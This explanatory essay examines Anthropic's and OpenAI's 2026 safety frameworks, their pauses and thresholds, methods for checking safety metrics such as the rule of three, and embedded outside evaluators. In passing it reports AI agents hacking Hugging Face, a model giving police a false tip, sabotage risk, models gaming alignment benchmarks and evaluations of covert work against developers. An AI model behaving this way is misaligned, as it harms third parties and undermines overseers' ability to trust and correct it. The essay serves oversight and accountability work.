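Until 2026, Anthropic publicly pledged not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also promised to pause training if its security was not ready for a more capable model.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the entire industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and in the July version Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

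Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if one serious competitor is careless, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't have to.

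thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the rewrite as the abandonment of many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The research organisation GovAI is more sympathetic. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

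Both readings have merit. Anthropic no longer suggests that it can keep catastrophic risk acceptable by following its own rules, and it is honest to admit that limit. But under the old pledge, outsiders could simply ask whether Anthropic had trained a dangerous model without the safeguards. Many of its firm promises are now about publishing documents. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass every year while its models became more dangerous. The Risk Reports should make this easier to notice, because Anthropic must use them to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and to admit when that danger is significant, even if other companies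 are worse.

One goal on the list has already been narrowed in a small way. The goal, which Anthropic called "world-class internal red-teaming", was to find weaknesses in its safeguards well enough to stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers in the long run. Anthropic defined success as matching the outsiders who compete for rewards in its bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), its automated system equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. The result is impressive, but it isn't evidence of how the system compares with a government's team of specialists, who might not enter a bug bounty.

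Anthropic retired another goal in October 2026, less than three weeks after its target date. It had stopped routinely checking samples of training data against Claude's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had not challenged its own arguments about Claude's alignment as much as it had intended. Outsiders can see this only because Anthropic keeps the old wording of its goals online.

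### A threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend heavily on its definition of a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has reworded that threshold several times.

| Policy version | What Anthropic says would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic; a second, higher threshold concerns a dramatic acceleration of progress |
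| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2026 | As in February, but the doubling must be in the progress of AI's overall abilities, not in researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles; steady progress does not count, even if AI is sustaining it |

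Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out the entry-level threshold by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This test became less useful as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar report, so Anthropic met part of that requirement without concluding that the model had crossed it.

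The July rewrite came two weeks later and has no entry-level threshold. A company's AI could therefore replace its junior researchers, and perhaps many senior ones, without crossing the research threshold. Anthropic suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. A separate threshold narrows this gap by covering AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage.

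Anthropic illustrates the July revision with a normal year in which more computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to threefold, but AI researchers brought it back to ninefold, they would have doubled the rate (3 × 3 = 9). The threshold would still not be crossed, because progress would be no faster than before.

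Anthropic defends this by saying that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may simply continue. That purpose is sensible, but in the example AI would produce half of the progress, and people could find it hard to check so much of the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It gives a plausible reason for each revision in its change log, so the rewording is not evidence of bad faith. But the rewording means that nobody outside the company can say in advance what would oblige Anthropic to delay a model.

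### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework also accounts for careless competitors, but as an exception to its promises. If another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

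The last condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards almost to a rival's level. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40. OpenAI's could stop only 41 and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI could argue that weaker safeguards would add little risk because attackers will already be using the rival's model. That argument might be correct, but the requirement to announce the change gives outsiders a chance to dispute it.

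Anthropic's policy goes further by making its promises to delay depend on its competitors even before a rival releases anything. When competition plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its research while deciding whether Astra was Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety. The article connects the pause with OpenAI's promise to stop at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's own posts also give a second cause, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which did not involve Astra.

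| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Just after the hack | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run was still on hold |
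| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The threshold probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the hack and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. But on 1 September the company wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to secure its systems. The dates support this later account. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause began no later than 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced its concern about Astra. Early test results may have contributed, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a few days. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so the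 two causes can't be separated completely.

The threshold did have other effects. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in Astra work that did not meet the stricter rules, and gave the possible Critical rating as the reason. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold. The finding also led OpenAI to monitor every use of Astra with tools, where it had previously required this only for training and tests. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. OpenAI would be unlikely to accept these delays and the extra computing if it regarded its framework as mere publicity.

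However, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the new security rules, although its framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. This may have complied with the framework, because the requirement ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August.

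OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning and two days after the rating was confirmed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the model's protections by then, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Much of the work on safeguards came before the formal rating, so the short interval does not show that they were inadequate. But the hack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to slow down, so the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if a threshold were its only reason to do so.

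## How to detect a safety measure that has replaced its goal

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one of their thresholds, and most customers see only the announcement. Even without a company's data, an outsider can often tell whether a safety figure supports the company's claim about it.

### Seven checks

1. List the harms that the safety goal names and estimate the measure's coverage, because even a perfect score says nothing about harm outside it. A count of leaked user data would have missed Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.
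2. Compare the words of the claim with the definition of the measure, because an accurate figure can accompany a claim that is too broad. Meta calls its proactive rate an indicator of how effectively it detects violations, but leaves out every violation it missed.
3. Look for changes in the definition, the denominator or the test set, because any of these can improve a figure without improving safety. At UC San Diego Health, replacing the vacation email with the password email would have cut clicks by 94% without any training.
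4. Test a condition close to the measured one that nobody had a reason to optimise, because a real improvement should usually carry over. Only one of seven small SUVs with good ratings did as well when testers crashed the passenger's side.
5. Compare the figure with an independent measure of outcomes, because a test score can improve while people are still getting hurt. Instagram's survey of bad experiences revealed unwanted sexual advances that Meta's prevalence figures did not cover.
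6. Check whether the figure tracks something it should not, because it may then rise without any work on safety. The correlation study found that larger training runs alone tended to bring better truthfulness scores.
7. Ask what would raise the figure while harm grew, because a company could do the same thing by accident. A firm's count of blocked leaks goes up when its employees paste more confidential records into a chatbot.

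A figure that fails one check does not support the claim, but the product may still be safe. Companies also change definitions for honest reasons, as Meta may have done with its count of user reports. It makes sense to begin with the checks that need only published documents: listing the harms, comparing the wording, looking for changes and imagining how the figure could mislead. Testing a neighbouring condition or finding an outcome measure usually takes money or cooperation.

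### The rule of three

Suppose a company sells an agent that handles email and files, and advertises that the agent is safe because it leaked nothing in 10,000 tests. That result is consistent with a range of leak rates, and a short calculation gives the upper end of the range.

If the agent leaks in a fraction p of its tasks and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

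(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the clean result is compatible with up to 300 leaks a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but these tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one leak a day, the company would need about three million tests without a leak.

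The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, are independent of one another, and catch every leak. If the company ran 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent almost always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 10,000 tests provide little more evidence than 100 tests would. The bound is then about 3%, or 30,000 leaks a day. If the tests were independent but the company's software detects only 60% of leaks, the bound is 0.05% instead of 0.03%. An attacker can also push the real leak rate above the bound by looking for situations that the tests left out.

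### The rest of the example

The rule of three also covers only what the company counted. Suppose its technical notes define a leak as a marked piece of confidential text appearing in a web address the agent requests. Under this definition, an agent leaks nothing when it emails the payroll to the wrong person or tells a stranger that the director earns "just under ninety thousand".

The tests provide even less evidence about other harms. At a million tasks a day, an agent that wrongly deleted one file in every 1,000 tasks would delete 1,000 files a day and still have a perfect record on leaks.

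Suppose that last year's notes reported six leaks in 5,000 tests, some of which involved email attachments, and that this year's tests have no attachments. This change alone could explain the fall from 0.12% to zero. A customer who suspects this could run 200 tests with attachments. If the agent leaks in three of them, the rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. Even the bottom of that range is ten times the company's upper bound, so the customer would learn more from these 200 tests than from the company's 10,000 tests without attachments.

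The customer could get an independent outcome measure from its own email system, which logs outgoing files whether or not the agent's developer counts them as leaks. The customer should also ask how many of the test tasks the agent completed. An agent that gives up can't leak much, so the developer could improve its leak figure by making the agent worse at its job. If the agent completed only 6,000 tasks, the upper bound on the leak rate for completed tasks is 0.05%.

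The figure would also stay perfect if the company let the agent make payments, however much harm that caused.

The company could fix the advertisement by writing, "In 10,000 tests, our agent put no marked confidential text into a web address. We did not test attachments or other kinds of harm." The company would sell fewer agents, but customers would know what to test next.

### Four claims that sound alike

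"Safe" in the original advertisement could stand for any of four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "We saw none" | No leak appeared in these tests | The test records |
| "It passed" | The result met a standard | The records, and a standard that somebody set before the tests |
| "It will not" | Customers will see no leaks | Tests that resemble real use, though these only limit the likely rate |
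| "It cannot" | Some mechanism makes a leak impossible | An explanation of the mechanism and proof that it is in place |

The 10,000 tests support the claim "we saw none". To judge the claim "it passed", a customer needs to know what result would have counted as a failure. This is hard to find out when a developer decides case by case how good its safeguards must be, as OpenAI does for its most dangerous models. The claim "it will not" is a prediction that can stop being true as soon as the developer updates the model or customers find new uses for it.

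No number of tests can prove that a system is unable to do something, but a fact about the system sometimes can. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't send data over the internet, even if an attacker persuades it to try. But someone has to check that there is really no connection, because in Anthropic's security exercises there was one.

### Several measures at once

Managers in the surrogation experiments were less likely to confuse a measure with its goal when they had several measures of that goal. But a company that averages its measures can miss a low score on one of them. An agent that scores 95 on four measures and 20 on the fifth averages a respectable 80, but it would fail if the company required at least 70 on every measure.

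*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licensing system in which a regulator would score an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing, and approve it only if every score reached a threshold. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the threshold. This makes it harder to approve a system on too few tests, since one that passes 20 out of 20 trials could still have a failure rate of about 14%. The proposal needs more work, because it defines risk as expected harm but requires a high risk score to pass. It also gives no simple way to put a number on qualities like alignment, so a regulator could end up with five weak proxies instead of one.

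### Hidden and rotating tests

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks. An outside body could help by keeping its test questions secret, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. But this protection weakens with repeated testing. If a developer can submit 50 versions of a model and release the one with the best score, it is optimising for the hidden test without having read the questions.

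Replacing some of a test's questions each year slows score inflation but makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a model gets 98% on the old questions and 88% on the new ones. Either the developer has optimised for the old questions or the new ones are harder. The testers can find out by running an older model that was finished before either set existed. If it does equally well on both, the new questions are probably no harder, and the ten-point gap suggests that the current model's score on the old questions was inflated.

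### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

The number of reports is a poor safety measure because, like an injury count, it depends partly on how willing staff are to report. The descriptions in the reports are more useful than the total, because other developers can use them to check whether their own models do the same thing. In a voluntary scheme, the company also decides what to report, so readers can't assume that six reports mean six incidents.

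### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims. The auditors would also judge each company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The proposed audits would cover much more than data-leak prevention. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social effects such as addiction or the encouragement of self-harm. Leaks of user data fall mainly under information security. Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system or company. Proxy substitution often involves this error.

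They define four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence readers can place in an audit. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

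Under the proposal, auditors would address the problem behind Goodhart's law by defining their own metrics instead of confirming ones the company had selected, and by protecting their criteria against gaming. They would also check that a test measures what it is meant to measure and resembles real conditions. Auditors would list the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would expire when those assumptions stopped being true, so a company could not keep citing a good result after changing the model.

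These aims sometimes conflict. Brundage and colleagues also want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but a company can train for a procedure it can reproduce. Auditors could reduce the conflict by publishing their methods but not the test questions.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, doubts that AI companies are ready for this kind of verification. She finds their claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, and thinks outside investigators should for now concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. That would also let other scientists judge the quality of the investigators' work. Her objection is strongest for broad claims such as "our models are aligned". An auditor can already verify a narrower claim, such as that the company's monitoring software covers every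 internal use of a model.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the auditing proposal. They have an interest in seeing more of this work because their organisations carry it out.

### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only when it was finished, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing only the finished model can also miss some of the worst risks, which come from models that a company uses internally or depend on how well the company monitors its models.

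In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

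In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, which Cotra wanted to avoid.

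The access still led to a judgment that outsiders could not have reached alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In the public version of that risk report, from August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was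 defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two, so comparing a claim with the measure behind it sometimes requires someone who has seen the measure.

Outside review may also change what a company publishes. After reviewing an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which Gyges thinks would often disqualify an accountant from auditing those companies. METR disagreed with Anthropic in November, which is some evidence of independence,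 but this doesn't answer the objection about authority, because a bank can't ask its regulator to leave.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. The table is based on OpenAI's descriptions and on the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length.

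| Assessor | What it examines | How it will work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
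| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's task is the most relevant to detecting when a measure has replaced its goal, because Transluce will examine the measures themselves. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the costs of computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

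OpenAI can see Transluce's report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can then say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can similarly explain the limits of its work, and its terms do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable if publication would help attackers, but a customer who buys the product in the meantime won't know about the problem.

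A stricter rule prevents Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If the greatest dangers arise before release, as Apollo Research argues, the public report could be accurate and still leave out the most important results.

Critics also object to the limits on conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It can publish what it learns from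 employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. These rules keep rumours out of the reports, but they may discourage employees from reporting problems that no test measures.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. He is right about the retreat, judging by the published terms, but even limited access to unreleased models and training records is more than most outside evaluators have had.

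### Costs and limits

Additional measures cost money and produce false alarms. If a safe product has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A company that has to pass every test will be tempted to loosen the standards or rerun failed tests until they pass, and outsiders will find it harder to tell false alarms from real ones. A few tests of different harms are usually more useful than many tests of the same harm.

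Audits can also become box-checking, and passing one did not protect Target's customers. An AI company could count its embedded evaluators and present the number as evidence of safety. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside evaluation also needs measurement standards, a duty to fix the problems it finds and clear responsibilities, or it could end up "as a checkbox exercise". A duty to fix problems would probably help most, because without one the company could ignore the auditor's report.

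For some goals, outcomes can't be measured soon enough to be useful. If a refinery has run for 30 years without a major explosion, the rule of three shows only that its yearly risk is probably below about 10%, and a 10% risk would still be appalling. This calculation is even less useful for a catastrophe that must never happen. A developer can count close calls, check that safeguards work and let outsiders look for failures it has missed, but these are all proxies too.
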